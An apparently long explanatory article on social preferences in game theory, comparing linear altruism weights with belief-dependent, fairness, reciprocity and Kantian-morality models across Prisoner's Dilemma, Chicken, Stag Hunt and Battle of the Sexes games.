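Hashidate also lets players hold different, and possibly mistaken, beliefs about each other. Suppose both players in Game B have a weight of 0.45. One thinks the other is 80% likely to cooperate, and so needs a weight of only 0.32 to cooperate, which this player has. The other thinks cooperation is only 20% likely, which raises the required weight to 0.56, so that player defects. The cooperator gets 0 and the defector gets 5, although they care about each other equally.

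From results like this, Hashidate concludes that cooperation depends less on how altruistic people are than on what they believe about each other. This is true only within limits. Optimism can make up for a lack of altruism in the other player, but in Games A and B, a player with a weight below 1/4 won't cooperate whatever they believe, and a player with a weight above 2/3 always will.

### Doubting one's own beliefs

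People may also distrust their own estimates of other people's weights. Hashidate models this with *multiplier preferences*, which economists use to describe decision-makers who fear that their model is wrong. The player starts with a best guess about the distribution of those weights, then considers less favourable distributions. Each alternative carries a penalty equal to its distance from the best guess multiplied by a number θ (theta). A very high θ means full confidence in the best guess. As θ falls, the player puts more probability on low weights.

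Hashidate applies this to the game with payoffs (10, 5, 1, 0). The player's best guess is that weights are spread evenly from 1/9 to 1. That puts 64% of people above 3/7, the cutoff for cooperating if they think the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. A player who doubts this guess estimates the share at 57% when θ is 20, 36% when it is 5, and 1% when it is 1. The estimate is below half when θ is below about 10.3, and Hashidate concludes that cooperation then unravels, even though the best guess was correct.

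This conclusion doesn't follow for the game in the example. Checking whether at least half of people have altruism weights above 3/7 is a shortcut that ignores how the other player responds in equilibrium, as Hashidate acknowledges. Greed exceeds fear in this game, so by Hashidate's cutoff formula, players who expect less cooperation need less altruism to cooperate. The cutoff is 1 for someone sure that the other player will cooperate and 1/9 for someone sure that the other will defect, so pessimism should encourage cooperation.

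A player with no confidence at all judges each action by its worst possible result. In Games A and B, for any weight from 0 to 1, both actions give their worst result when the other player defects. This player therefore acts as if facing a defector, and cooperates if their weight is above 1/4 in Game A or 2/3 in Game B.

| Weights spread evenly from 0 to 1 | Game A | Game B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who cooperate with full confidence | 55% | 62% |
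| Share who cooperate with complete caution | 75% | 33% |

In Hashidate's example, complete caution would raise the share who cooperate from 57% to practically everyone.

Hashidate proposes testing the prediction that, among people who are equally altruistic and hold the same beliefs about a partner's generosity, those who are more confident in their beliefs cooperate more. The calculation above supports this prediction for games like B, where people cooperate because they expect others to. It predicts the opposite for games like A, so an experiment would need to include both kinds of game.

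## Does the weight on the other player's payoff have a definite meaning?

So far, a player's weight on the other player's payoff has been a plain number, such as 1/2. The meaning of that number depends on what the payoffs in the table measure and in which units.

### Counting the same concern twice

In most game theory, a player's payoff is a utility that already reflects everything the player cares about, including other people. Adding λ times the other player's payoff to it counts the player's concern for the other player twice.

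Suppose both players in Game A have a weight of 1/2, and an analyst asks them how much they would like each outcome. Their answers are the transformed payoffs, (T, R, P, S) = (5, 4.5, 1.5, 2.5). If the analyst mistakes these for material payoffs and adds half of the other player's number again, the result is (6.25, 6.75, 2.25, 5), which makes cooperation dominant. In the actual pure equilibria, one player cooperates and the other defects. Counting a shared weight λ twice has the same effect as a weight of

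2λ/(1 + λ²),

which is 0.8 when λ is 1/2.

The linear model avoids this mistake by starting from material payoffs. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, defends this approach on practical grounds. Game theorists assume they know the players' final preferences, but often they know only the firms' profits or the money at stake, so a model of altruism has to supply the preferences.

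That works less well when no money is at stake. In Battle of the Sexes, the payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 stand for how much two people enjoy their evening. If player 1 enjoys it partly because player 2 is having a good time, the numbers already include some altruism. Jamison suggests using the utility a person would get if nobody else were affected, or if the person hadn't yet thought about anyone else. This base payoff still includes pride in doing good or hurt at a betrayal, and excludes only feelings about the other player's welfare.

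But it is hard to imagine how much someone would enjoy a concert with a companion if they didn't care whether the companion enjoyed it. Two analysts could reasonably disagree about how much of the person's enjoyment comes from caring about the companion's, and would then infer different weights from the same behaviour. The weight is more clearly defined when the payoffs are money, points or offspring.

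### Dollars and quarters

Even when payoffs are in money, the size of a weight depends on the units. Suppose the payoffs in Game A are in dollars, but someone records player 2's payoffs in quarters, which makes the numbers four times as large. Two selfish players still defect, but the thresholds for cooperating all change.

| Threshold for cooperating | Both in dollars | Player 2 in quarters |
|---|---|---|
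| Player 1, against a defector | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Player 1, against a cooperator | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| Player 2, against a defector | 1/4 | 1 |
| Player 2, against a cooperator | 2/3 | 8/3 |

If both weights stay at 1/2, player 1 now always cooperates and player 2 always defects, although nothing has changed except the bookkeeping.

Segal and Sobel (1999), in *Tit for Tat*, answer this objection by rescaling the weights along with the payoffs. If player 1 values player 2's dollar at half a dollar, he values player 2's quarter at an eighth of a dollar, so his weight becomes 1/8. Player 2 values player 1's dollar at half a dollar, which is two quarters, so her weight becomes 2. With these weights, both players' best replies are the same as before. A weight, like an exchange rate, therefore has a definite meaning only when we know the units on both sides.

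There may be no agreed rate for converting one person's happiness into another's. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, quotes Jeremy Bentham's complaint about adding up different people's happiness: "you might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears."

The linear model requires less than this complaint suggests. To find player 1's best replies, we only need to know how much of their own payoff player 1 would give up to raise player 2's by one unit. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, point out that this kind of comparison is within one person's preferences. We can infer it from the person's choices, just as we can infer how someone trades apples for pears.

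We need a common unit of payoff to make claims about both players at once, such as that they are equally altruistic, that a weight of 1 is full altruism, or that one outcome has a higher total payoff than another. Jamison explicitly assumes that such comparisons are possible.

The product of the two weights, λ₁λ₂, doesn't depend on the units of the payoffs. In the example, it is 1/4 whether the weights are 1/2 and 1/2 or 1/8 and 2. This product matters when people care about each other's happiness.

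### Caring about the other's satisfaction

If player 1 is glad when player 2 is happy, it seems odd to count only player 2's material payoff, because player 2's happiness may also include pleasure at player 1's good fortune. Ted Bergstrom posed this puzzle in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* (1989), using a Romeo and Juliet who love both spaghetti and each other.

Let U₁ and U₂ be the players' overall satisfaction, and a and b their material payoffs, as before. Then

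U₁ = a + λ₁U₂ and U₂ = b + λ₂U₁.

Putting the second equation into the first gives U₁ = a + λ₁b + λ₁λ₂U₁, so

U₁ = (a + λ₁b)/(1 − λ₁λ₂).

The numerator of this fraction is player 1's utility in the linear model. The denominator is the same in every outcome, and it is positive as long as λ₁λ₂ is below 1. Player 1 therefore ranks all outcomes, including random ones, exactly as in the linear model, and the equilibria are the same.

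For example, in Game A with both weights at 1/2, two cooperators start with 3 each. Each adds half of the other's 3 and gets 4.5. Each then adds half of the other's 4.5 to the original 3 and gets 5.25. Repeating this step brings each payoff closer to 6. All four payoffs end up 4/3 times as large as in the linear model, so no best reply changes.

Simon and colleagues report another double-counting objection, from Bell and Keeney, that one person's enjoyment pleases the other, which in turn adds to the first person's enjoyment. Simon and colleagues reply that the two equations can be solved together, without following each round of this feedback. The solution determines how each player ranks the outcomes, but the objection still applies if someone adds the two players' satisfactions together. If player 1 gives player 2 a weight of 1/2, player 2 is selfish, and their material payoffs are a and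 b, then their satisfactions are a + 0.5b and b. These add up to a + 1.5b, so a dollar counts for more if it goes to player 2, whom player 1 cares about. Adding up material payoffs instead avoids this.

The equivalence also depends on how we measure satisfaction. In Jamison's examples, each player's satisfaction is a weighted average, such as half their own material payoff plus half the other's satisfaction. A player of this type behaves as if λ were 1 against a selfish opponent, but only 1/2 against an opponent of the same type, because that opponent's satisfaction depends less on their own payoff. Jamison uses a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 3 and raises the other's by 9. A player cooperates with a selfish opponent only if they give the opponent's satisfaction a weight of more than 1/4. If the opponent is the half-and-half type, the weight must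 be more than 2/5.

Jamison explains that an opponent's defection hurts an altruist less, because the altruist takes some comfort in the defector's gain. In the two equations above, an altruist gets the same comfort but still counts their own material payoff in full, so player 1's choices don't depend on player 2's weight. The two versions make different predictions when a player keeps the same weights against different opponents.

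### When people care too much

If both weights are 1, the equations become U₁ = a + U₂ and U₂ = b + U₁. Adding them gives a + b = 0, so there is no solution unless the material payoffs cancel out. Full altruism can therefore mean that each player weighs both material payoffs equally, but not that each counts the other's satisfaction in full.

Above this limit, the algebra gives a strange answer. If both weights are 2, then U₁ = −(a + 2b)/3, so player 1 is worse off whenever either player receives more. Jamison considers two such people who each receive 1. Their satisfaction grows with each round, from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on, yet the formula gives −1. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, call this kind of solution absurd. Jamison excludes it by defining satisfaction as the number that the rounds approach, if they approach one.

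Love mixed with hate can also fail this test. Suppose player 1 has a weight of 1, player 2 has a weight of −1, and both receive a payoff of 1. The formula gives player 1 a satisfaction of 1, but the round-by-round calculation gives 1, 2, 1, 0 and repeats that cycle forever.

*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) studies when people who care about each other's utility have well-defined preferences over who gets what. For two benevolent people, the condition is λ₁λ₂ < 1. Bergstrom's *Interrelated Consumer Preference and Voluntary Exchange* (1971) identifies a related puzzle, in which two people disagree because each wants the other to have the better part.

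Romeo and Juliet can quarrel because each wants the other to have the same spaghetti, even if they care only about material payoffs, their own and each other's. Let λ₁ be the weight Romeo puts on Juliet's payoff and λ₂ the weight she puts on his. Suppose Romeo can give up x units of spaghetti so that Juliet gains y. Romeo wants to do this if λ₁y > x, and Juliet wants to stop him if λ₂x > y. Both can be true only if λ₁λ₂ is above 1. If the product is 1 or less, they may still disagree, but not because both want to give the same spaghetti away.

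Ray and Vohra prove a result about people who stay within the limits. Suppose each player's utility depends only on their own action and the other players' utilities, utilities respond continuously to each other, and the equations always have a single, stable solution. Then, whether the players love or hate each other, every equilibrium is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Mutual love or hate therefore can't create a Prisoner's Dilemma under these conditions. The Prisoner's Dilemma itself doesn't meet them, because defecting directly lowers the other player's material payoff.

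### Is pure altruism inconsistent?

Powers and colleagues write that pure altruism is "logically inconsistent" and becomes consistent only when people balance it with some selfishness. They test a preference by transforming the payoffs, then applying the same transformation to the result, and so on. They call the preference consistent if the equilibria never change after the first round.

Pure altruists care only about each other's payoffs. When both players are pure altruists, the first round swaps their payoffs and the second swaps them back. In Game A, they cooperate after the first round and defect after the second, so pure altruism does fail the test. But partial altruism also fails, and full spite passes.

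| Both players' preference | Game A after one round | Game A after two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish (λ = 0) | both defect | both defect | passes |
| Partly altruistic (λ = 1/2) | one cooperates, the other defects | both cooperate | fails |
| Fully altruistic (λ = 1) | both cooperate | both cooperate | passes |
| Fully spiteful (λ = −1) | both defect | both defect | passes |
| Pure altruist | both cooperate | both defect | fails |

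The test repeats the analyst's mistake from the start of this section. After one round, the payoffs already include a weight of 1/2. A second round raises it to 0.8, and a third to about 0.93. The weight rises because each round counts the altruism again, which doesn't show that partial altruists contradict themselves.

Jamison explains the problem with defining a person's utility in terms of itself. Suppose an altruist's utility is the average of that same utility and a selfish player's utility. Then U₁ = ½U₁ + ½U₂, which means U₁ = U₂, so the altruist's utility doesn't depend on their own material payoff.

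Simon and colleagues show that if both people care only about each other's *satisfaction*, the equations reduce to U₁ = U₂ and U₂ = U₁, which don't determine which outcome either person prefers. Two friends have this problem if each wants only to eat wherever the other wants to eat. The problem goes away if one of them even slightly prefers noodles. Pure altruists who care about each other's material payoffs don't have this problem, because those payoffs are already in the game's payoff table.

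### Players who serve only each other

Such players have their own equilibrium concept, the *Berge equilibrium*, which Claude Berge introduced in 1957. In a Berge equilibrium of a two-player game, each player's action gives the other the highest payoff possible, given what the other is doing. Colman, Körner and colleagues (2011) prove in *Mutual support in games* that this is the same as a Nash equilibrium of the game with the two players' payoffs exchanged.

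In Game A, the exchange changes (T, R, P, S) from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (0, 3, 1, 5), so cooperation becomes dominant. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only Berge equilibrium, as it is in every Prisoner's Dilemma.

Battle of the Sexes is harder for selfless players. With the payoffs exchanged, it looks like this:

| Exchanged payoffs | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

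Meeting at either concert is still an equilibrium. But player 1, who loves Bach, now prefers to meet at the Stravinsky concert, and player 2 prefers the Bach concert. If each goes to the other's favourite, they miss each other. In the mixed equilibrium, this happens with probability 4/9. They meet with probability 4/9, no more often than two selfish players do.

Selflessness doesn't always produce a pure equilibrium either. Colman and colleagues describe two housemates painting their bedrooms. One wants the rooms to match and the other wants them to differ. If each tries only to please the other, the first wants the rooms to differ and the second wants them to match, so one of them always wants to switch colours and there is still no pure equilibrium.

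Colman and colleagues check all 12 kinds of symmetric two-by-two game in which each player strictly ranks the four outcomes. The pure Nash and Berge equilibria are the same in six of them. Two of the others have one equilibrium of each kind, and the two equilibria differ. One is the Prisoner's Dilemma, where selfless players do better. The other is the "lovers' dilemma" described earlier, where selfish players here get 3 each and selfless players get 2 each.

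A stricter version, the *Berge–Vaisman equilibrium*, also requires each player to get at least as much as they could guarantee for themselves. This rules out the bad outcome of the lovers' dilemma, where either player could guarantee 3 by acting selfishly. A selfish player may still gain by leaving such an equilibrium, although Colman and colleagues claim otherwise. In Game A, mutual cooperation meets the requirement because it gives each player 3, more than the 1 that either could guarantee, but a selfish player would get 5 by defecting.

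Unlike equilibria with intermediate weights, Berge equilibria have the advantage of not depending on the units of the payoffs. A player who cares only about the other's payoff makes the same choices whether we record that payoff in dollars or quarters.

### Why a fixed weight?

People could combine the two payoffs in many ways other than adding a multiple of one to the other. Segal and Sobel show what we have to assume to get the linear form. They hold player 2's strategy fixed and consider how player 1 ranks their own strategies, including random mixtures. Besides continuity, they make two main assumptions:

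- If player 1 prefers one strategy to another, mixing both with a third strategy in the same proportions doesn't reverse the preference.
- If two strategies give player 2 the same payoff, player 1 prefers the one that gives player 1 more.

It follows that player 1 maximises a + λb for some λ. If we plot each strategy as a point, with player 1's average payoff on one axis and player 2's on the other, the first assumption means that the lines joining equally good points are straight and parallel. Their slope gives the weight λ. This assumption also rules out some sensible-looking preferences, such as preferring to toss a coin for a prize over giving it outright to either person.

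In this theorem, a and b are utilities, which needn't be proportional to money. Jamison's claim that no linear model can explain why someone would share part of $10, instead of all or none of it, holds if each extra dollar is worth the same. But if each person's payoff is the square root of the money they receive, someone who puts a weight of 1/2 on the other person's payoff keeps $8 and gives away $2. The same approach could explain why CORE Econ's Zoë shares some but not all of her winnings.

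The theorem also allows the weight to depend on player 2's expected action. In Game A, no fixed weight makes a player cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors, but a weight of 0.7 towards a cooperator and zero towards a defector does.

When player 1 has only two actions, this theorem, like Baumann's, hardly restricts their behaviour. We can't work out the exact weight from one choice either. If someone cooperates with a cooperator in Game A, we learn only that their weight is at least 2/3.

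A varying weight can even change what counts as a dominant action. In Segal and Sobel's example, a cook serves beef or pheasant and a guest brings red or white wine.

| Cook, guest | Red | White |
|---|---|---|
| **Beef** | 15, 30 | 9, 10 |
| **Pheasant** | 20, 20 | 10, 20 |

The cook prefers pheasant with either wine. If the guest brings red, however, the cook is grateful and serves beef to please the guest if the weight is above 1/2. If the guest brings white, the cook is annoyed and serves beef to spoil the guest's meal if the weight is below −1/10. With any fixed weight, an action that is best against both wines would also be best against a random choice between them. Here, a cook who expects red or white with equal probability may feel neither grateful nor annoyed, and so serve pheasant. A selfish guest gets 20 from either wine with pheasant and is willing to choose at random, so this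 is an equilibrium, even though beef is the cook's only best reply to each wine.

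## How do fairness, reciprocity and moral rules change the same games?

In some economic models, a weight like that of Segal and Sobel's cook depends on which player is ahead or on how kindly the other player is acting. Other models drop the weight and assume that people ask what would happen if everyone acted as they do. For the games above, these models often give different equilibria from the linear model and from each other.

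### Envy and guilt

The best-known rival is the model of inequity aversion that Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, built to explain bargaining and public-goods experiments. A player with material payoff a, facing another with payoff b, maximises

a − α(b − a) when behind, and a − β(a − b) when ahead.

The number α (envy) measures how much the player dislikes being behind, and β (guilt) measures how much the player dislikes being ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assume that guilt lies between 0 and 1 and never exceeds envy.

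Collecting the terms in a and b turns each half of the formula into the linear model. A player who is ahead puts a weight of β/(1 − β) on the other's payoff, and one who is behind puts a weight of −α/(1 + α) on it. The same person is therefore altruistic when ahead and spiteful when behind. If guilt (β) is 1/2, the weight is 1, so the player is just willing to hand over a dollar. If envy (α) is 4, the weight is −4/5, so the player would pay a dollar to lower the other's payoff by $1.25.

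In Game A, only the unequal outcomes change:

| Game A with envy and guilt | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | −5α, 5 − 5β |
| **Player 1 defects** | 5 − 5β, −5α | 1, 1 |

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if 5 − 5β is at most 3, which means β is at least 0.4. This is equivalent to the linear model's threshold of 2/3, since β/(1 − β) = 0.4/0.6 = 2/3. Mutual defection is also always an equilibrium. A player who cooperates with a defector falls behind, and nobody in this model gives up money to fall behind, so the Chicken pattern of one cooperator and one defector is never an equilibrium. Enough guilt therefore turns Game A into a Stag Hunt, which is impossible with a shared linear weight. Moderate linear altruism turns it into Chicken instead.

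However, the cooperative equilibrium is hard to reach. A player in Game A with guilt of 1/2 and envy of 1/2 cooperates only if at least 88% sure that the other will. With envy of 1, the figure is 92%. Mutual defection is the risk-dominant equilibrium of every Prisoner's Dilemma in this model because, against someone equally likely to cooperate or defect, a cooperator is as likely to end up behind as a defector is to end up ahead, and envy is at least as strong as guilt.

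An inequity-averse player also defects against a selfish one, whereas a linear altruist with a weight above 1/4 would cooperate. Fehr and Schmidt find that in larger groups, too, a few selfish people can stop everyone else from contributing to a public good.

The opposite can happen if players can punish each other. Suppose each player can give up 1 after Game A to reduce the other's payoff by 10, and that player 1 has guilt of 1/2 and envy of 1, while player 2 is selfish. If player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects, player 1 values the result at −5. Punishing changes the payoffs to −1 and −5, which player 1 values at −3, so player 1 punishes. Player 2 can foresee this and cooperates. Player 1 also prefers cooperating, which is worth 3, to defecting on a cooperator, which is worth 2.5. No linear player would both punish and cooperate in this way, because one with a positive weight never gives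 up payoff to punish, and one with a negative weight never cooperates for the other's sake.

Envy matters more in Chicken. With payoffs (T, R, P, S) = (4, 3, 0, 1), a driver who swerves while the other goes straight gets 1 − 3α, compared with 0 in a crash. If envy is above 1/3, the driver prefers to crash, so mutual defection becomes an equilibrium. If guilt is also above 1/3, mutual swerving is an equilibrium as well, and the game becomes a Stag Hunt. Swerving can never be strictly dominant, because that would take guilt above 1/3 and envy below 1/3, and the model assumes that guilt does not exceed envy.

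The Stag Hunt with payoffs (3, 4, 2, 0) keeps both of its equilibria at every level of envy and guilt. In Battle of the Sexes, envy above 1 makes each person prefer an evening alone to meeting at the other's favourite concert, so they never meet. The same happens when two linear players have weights between −1 and −1/2.

The inequity-aversion model compares the players' totals, so the result depends on what they had to begin with. Suppose player 1 receives a bonus of 5 before playing Game A. The bonus changes nothing in the linear model. But an inequity-averse player 1 is now never behind, and with guilt above 0.2 cooperates with a defector. Player 2 is never ahead and always defects, so both end up with 5.

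### Two weights instead of one

Charness and Rabin (2002), in *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests*, put many of these motives into one formula. A player maximises

(1 − ρ)a + ρb when ahead, and (1 − σ)a + σb when behind.

If ρ (rho) and σ (sigma) are equal, this is the linear model in its weighted-average form, with positive values for altruists and negative values for spiteful players. Setting ρ = β and σ = −α gives Fehr and Schmidt's model. Charness and Rabin also describe *competitive* players, for whom σ ≤ ρ ≤ 0, and players with *social-welfare preferences*, for whom 0 < σ ≤ ρ. Players with social-welfare preferences always want more for both players, but they care most about whoever has less.

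In a symmetric game with T > S, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when

ρ ≥ (T − R)/(T − S),

and mutual defection is one when

σ ≤ (P − S)/(T − S).

A player's concern when ahead counteracts greed (T − R), and concern when behind counteracts fear (P − S). The linear model links these two concerns. For Game A, the cutoffs are 0.4 and 0.2.

| Game A | σ below 0.2 | σ above 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| **ρ below 0.4** | both defect | one cooperates, the other defects |
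| **ρ above 0.4** | both cooperate or both defect | both cooperate |

As a linear player's altruism rises, ρ and σ rise together, so the game passes from the top left of the table to the top right and then to the bottom right. If players care much more about each other when ahead than when behind, the game passes through the bottom left instead. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, for example, each does best to match the other. Caring little about people who are already ahead is therefore enough for conditional cooperation in Game A, and players don't need to dislike the other person doing better.

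Charness and Rabin tried to separate these motives in 29 small games with 467 participants. They argue that earlier experiments mixed the motives together, because participants could hurt someone only when doing so also reduced inequality and when they had a reason to retaliate. In games that separated the motives, few people paid to lower the payoff of someone who was ahead. About half were willing to give up a little to help the other person a lot, even if this increased inequality. On average, people put a large weight on the other's payoff when they were ahead and a weight near zero when they were behind.

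Chicken shows why this matters. A driver with ρ above 1/3 and σ near zero always swerves, which Fehr and Schmidt's assumptions rule out.

The formula also has a term for reciprocity. If the other player has misbehaved, both ρ and σ fall by an amount θ. Suppose a player has ρ = 0.5 and σ = 0.3, and so always cooperates in Game A. If this player regards defection as misbehaviour and θ is 0.2, σ falls to 0.1 against a defector, and mutual defection becomes an equilibrium again. This version is weak because it doesn't define "misbehaved", although Charness and Rabin add a fuller model in an appendix. David Levine's model, covered in the next section, instead ties the weight to how altruistic the other player seems.

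### Returning kindness and unkindness

Rabin (1993) defined good and bad behaviour precisely in *Incorporating Fairness into Game Theory and Economics*. In this model, people help those who are kind to them, hurt those who are unkind, and judge kindness by what the other person could have done instead.

To measure player 1's kindness, hold fixed what player 1 expects player 2 to do, and look at the payoffs player 1 could give player 2. Discard any option that is worse for both players than another. The *equitable payoff* is halfway between the highest and lowest payoffs to player 2 that remain. Then

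kindness = (player 2's payoff − equitable payoff) / (player 2's highest payoff − player 2's lowest payoff),

where the bottom line includes the discarded options.

If player 2 is expected to cooperate in Game A, player 1 can give player 2 either 3 or 0. The equitable payoff is 1.5, so cooperating has a kindness of 1/2 and defecting has a kindness of −1/2. In any two-action game, these are the only possible values when the action that is better for one player is worse for the other. When one action is better for both, choosing it has a kindness of 0, since it involves no sacrifice, and choosing the other has a kindness of −1.

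Each player maximises

own material payoff + other's kindness × (1 + own kindness).

A *fairness equilibrium* is a pair of strategies in which each player maximises this expression and holds correct beliefs, including about what the other player believes.

Material payoffs can be any size, but kindness always lies between −1 and 1/2, so the stakes matter. Suppose every payoff in Game A is multiplied by X. If both players cooperate, each is treated with a kindness of 1/2. Defecting would earn a player 2X more but lower that player's own kindness by 1, which reduces their utility by 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. Mutual cooperation is therefore a fairness equilibrium only if X is at most 1/4. In Game B, where the temptation is half as large, X can be up to 1/2. Mutual defection is an equilibrium at any stakes, because defecting both earns more and hurts an unkind opponent. With the original payoffs (X = 1),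 players like these therefore defect in both games.

A player in such a game never gives up more than half a unit to repay a kindness, no matter how much the other gains from it. We can still express the motive as a weight by dividing the other player's kindness by the range of payoffs at stake for that player. In mutual cooperation in Game A, the weight is (1/2)/(3X) = 1/(6X), which equals the linear threshold of 2/3 at X = 1/4. In mutual defection, the weight is −1/(8X). Doubling the stakes halves both weights. *A Characterization of Intrinsic Reciprocity* (Segal and Sobel, 2008) treats Rabin's model as a special case of a weight that changes with expected play, and gives conditions under which the weight rises whenever the opponent is nicer.

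Chicken behaves very differently at low stakes. Take the payoffs (4, 3, 0, 1) and multiply them by X.

| Stakes | Fairness equilibria in pure actions |
|---|---|
| X below 1/2 | both swerve; both go straight |
| X between 1/2 and 1 | both go straight; one swerves and the other goes straight |
| X above 1 | one swerves and the other goes straight |

When the stakes are low, a driver who has to swerve for someone who won't is angry enough to crash instead, so the usual equilibria, where one driver swerves and the other doesn't, no longer hold. Crashing remains an equilibrium up to X = 1 because each driver is as hostile as possible, with a kindness of −1, and swerving would reward that hostility.

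Rabin proves that this pattern is general. When the stakes are high enough, the fairness equilibria are roughly the ordinary Nash equilibria. When the stakes are low enough, they are roughly the outcomes in which each player gives the other as much as possible (the Berge equilibria described earlier) and those in which each gives the other as little as possible. Rabin also proves that every game has at least one fairness equilibrium in which neither player is kind.

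Rabin argues that mutual cooperation and mutual defection can't both be equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma when the players are altruists with a fixed weight. This is true of Rabin's example, with payoffs (6, 4, 1, 0), and of Game A, because in both games it takes less altruism to cooperate with a defector than with a cooperator. But in Game B, both outcomes are equilibria at any fixed weight between 1/4 and 2/3.

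Battle of the Sexes is a better example in support of the model. With the payoffs multiplied by X, meeting at either concert is a fairness equilibrium at any stakes. When X is below 1, it is also a fairness equilibrium for each person to go to their own favourite, so that both get 0. Suppose player 2 is at the Stravinsky concert. If player 1 thinks that player 2 expected to meet there, player 1 has no reason for resentment and wants to go too. But if player 1 thinks that player 2 expected player 1 to be at the Bach concert, then player 2 seems to have chosen to leave them both with 0, and player 1 would rather stay with Bach than reward that. Player 1's strict preference reverses even though player 2's action is the same. No payoff table can produce this reversal, because a table gives only one ranking of player 1's replies to each action.

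In Rabin's model, motives also matter when a player has no choice. If player 2 is forced to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating isn't kind, so player 1 has no kindness to return and defects. Rabin acknowledges that the prediction is stark because the model leaves out ordinary altruism. Later evidence suggests that this omission was serious. Charness and Rabin report that people were mostly just as willing to make helpful sacrifices when the other person had done nothing to earn them, and they describe the earlier interpretation, including Rabin's own, as misleading. They found much clearer evidence that people withdraw their goodwill from those who have acted selfishly.

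The other difficulty is that Rabin's formula depends on the unit of payoff. Game A is the same game in dollars or in cents, but to use the formula we have to decide how many dollars equal one unit of kindness. Rabin sets no such rate and calls the results for particular games qualitative.

### What if everyone did the same?

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, study people who don't care about the other player's payoff at all. They care partly about their own payoff and partly about doing what would be best if everyone did it, in the spirit of Immanuel Kant's rule that one should act only on principles one could want everyone to follow. Such a player maximises

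(1 − κ) × actual payoff + κ × payoff if the other player acted the same way.

The number κ (kappa) is the *degree of morality*, which runs from 0 for a selfish player to 1 for a fully Kantian one.

Suppose for now that players can only choose pure actions. In Game A, a moral player who faces a cooperator gets 3 from cooperating and 5(1 − κ) + κ from defecting. The last term is κ times 1, the payoff each player would get if both defected. Cooperating is better when κ is above 1/2. Against a defector, cooperating is worth 3κ and defecting is worth 1, so the threshold is 1/3. When κ is between these thresholds, one player cooperates and the other defects in equilibrium, as with linear altruists whose weights are between 1/4 and 2/3. In Game B, the threshold is 1/3 against a cooperator and 1/2 against a defector, so when κ is between them, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria.

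Altruism and morality differ most clearly in coordination games. Suppose two people each get 2 if both choose the first action, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. If both are choosing the second action and one switches to the first, both payoffs fall from 1 to 0. An altruist therefore won't switch, whatever weight they put on the other person's payoff. A moral player values switching at 2κ and staying at 1, so when κ is above 1/2, both choosing the second action is no longer an equilibrium.

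The later *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists* (Alger and Weibull, 2017) makes the broader claim that morality can remove inefficient equilibria in coordination games and altruism can't. But altruism can also remove them in some Stag Hunts. With payoffs (3, 5, 1, 0), altruism removes mutual hare hunting at a weight of 1/2, and morality does so at κ = 1/5. With payoffs (3, 4, 2, 0), only morality does, at κ = 1/2.

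A moral player can leave the other player worse off than an altruistic or even a selfish one would. Alger and Weibull credit the economist Ariel Rubinstein with an example that we can present as a Battle of the Sexes, in which both players get 0 if both insist or both give way, and otherwise the one who insists gets 2 and the other gets 1. In a country where everybody insists, a selfish or fully altruistic visitor gives way, so the local person gets 2. A fully Kantian visitor follows the rule that would be best if both players followed it, which is to toss a coin to decide whether to insist. The local person then gets only 1 on average instead of 2.

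### Moral players who can toss coins

That visitor strictly prefers tossing a coin to either action, whereas linear players mix only when they are indifferent between the two. A moral player also considers what would happen if both players independently used the same mixture, which may be better than both choosing the same action for certain.

This changes the thresholds in Game A. Suppose κ is 0.3 and the other player defects. Defecting is worth 1 and cooperating 0.9, but cooperating with probability 1/3 is worth 1.03. A small chance of cooperating lowers the player's own payoff only a little, and would raise both players' payoffs a lot if both did the same. Mutual defection therefore stops being an equilibrium at κ = 1/4, below the pure-action threshold of 1/3.

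Alger and Weibull's formulas show that moral players in Game A always defect when κ is below 1/4 and always cooperate when it is above 2/3. In between, there is a symmetric equilibrium in which each cooperates with probability

(4κ − 1)/(1 + κ).

These thresholds and this mixture are the same as in the linear model, with κ in place of λ. But the Chicken pattern can disappear. At κ = 0.4, the lone cooperator would do better by cooperating only three quarters of the time, and in the only equilibrium each player cooperates with probability 0.43.

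In Game B, mixing does not change the thresholds for moral players. Because the actions are strategic complements, two players who use the same mixture do worse than they would on average by both cooperating or both defecting, so a moral player never gains from mixing. The thresholds stay at 1/3 and 1/2, compared with 1/4 and 2/3 for altruists. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium for altruists with a concern of 0.3 for the other player's payoff, but not for moral players with a degree of morality of 0.3.

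### Games between relatives

The pure-action thresholds of 1/3 and 1/2 appeared earlier as the relatedness needed for cooperation to resist or invade defection in Game A. They match exactly because biologists had already derived the moral player's formula for a different purpose.

Bergstrom (2000), in *Evolution of Behavior in Family Games*, compares two ways of calculating what natural selection favours between relatives. Let g(x, y) be the payoff from using strategy x against strategy y, and let r be the players' relatedness. *Inclusive fitness* is

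g(x, y) + r g(y, x),

which is the linear model with λ = r. *Personal fitness* is

(1 − r)g(x, y) + r g(x, x),

which is the moral player's formula with κ = r. Inclusive fitness counts the help an animal gives to its relatives, and personal fitness counts the help it receives from them.

The second formula comes from a case in which one parent carries a rare gene for strategy x and everyone else plays y. Each child inherits the gene with probability 1/2, so a child who has it faces a full sibling who is equally likely to play x or y. The gene spreads if that child's average payoff is higher than the payoff from y against y. Bergstrom calls the resulting rule "semi-Kantian" because siblings behave as if each thought the other had an even chance of copying them.

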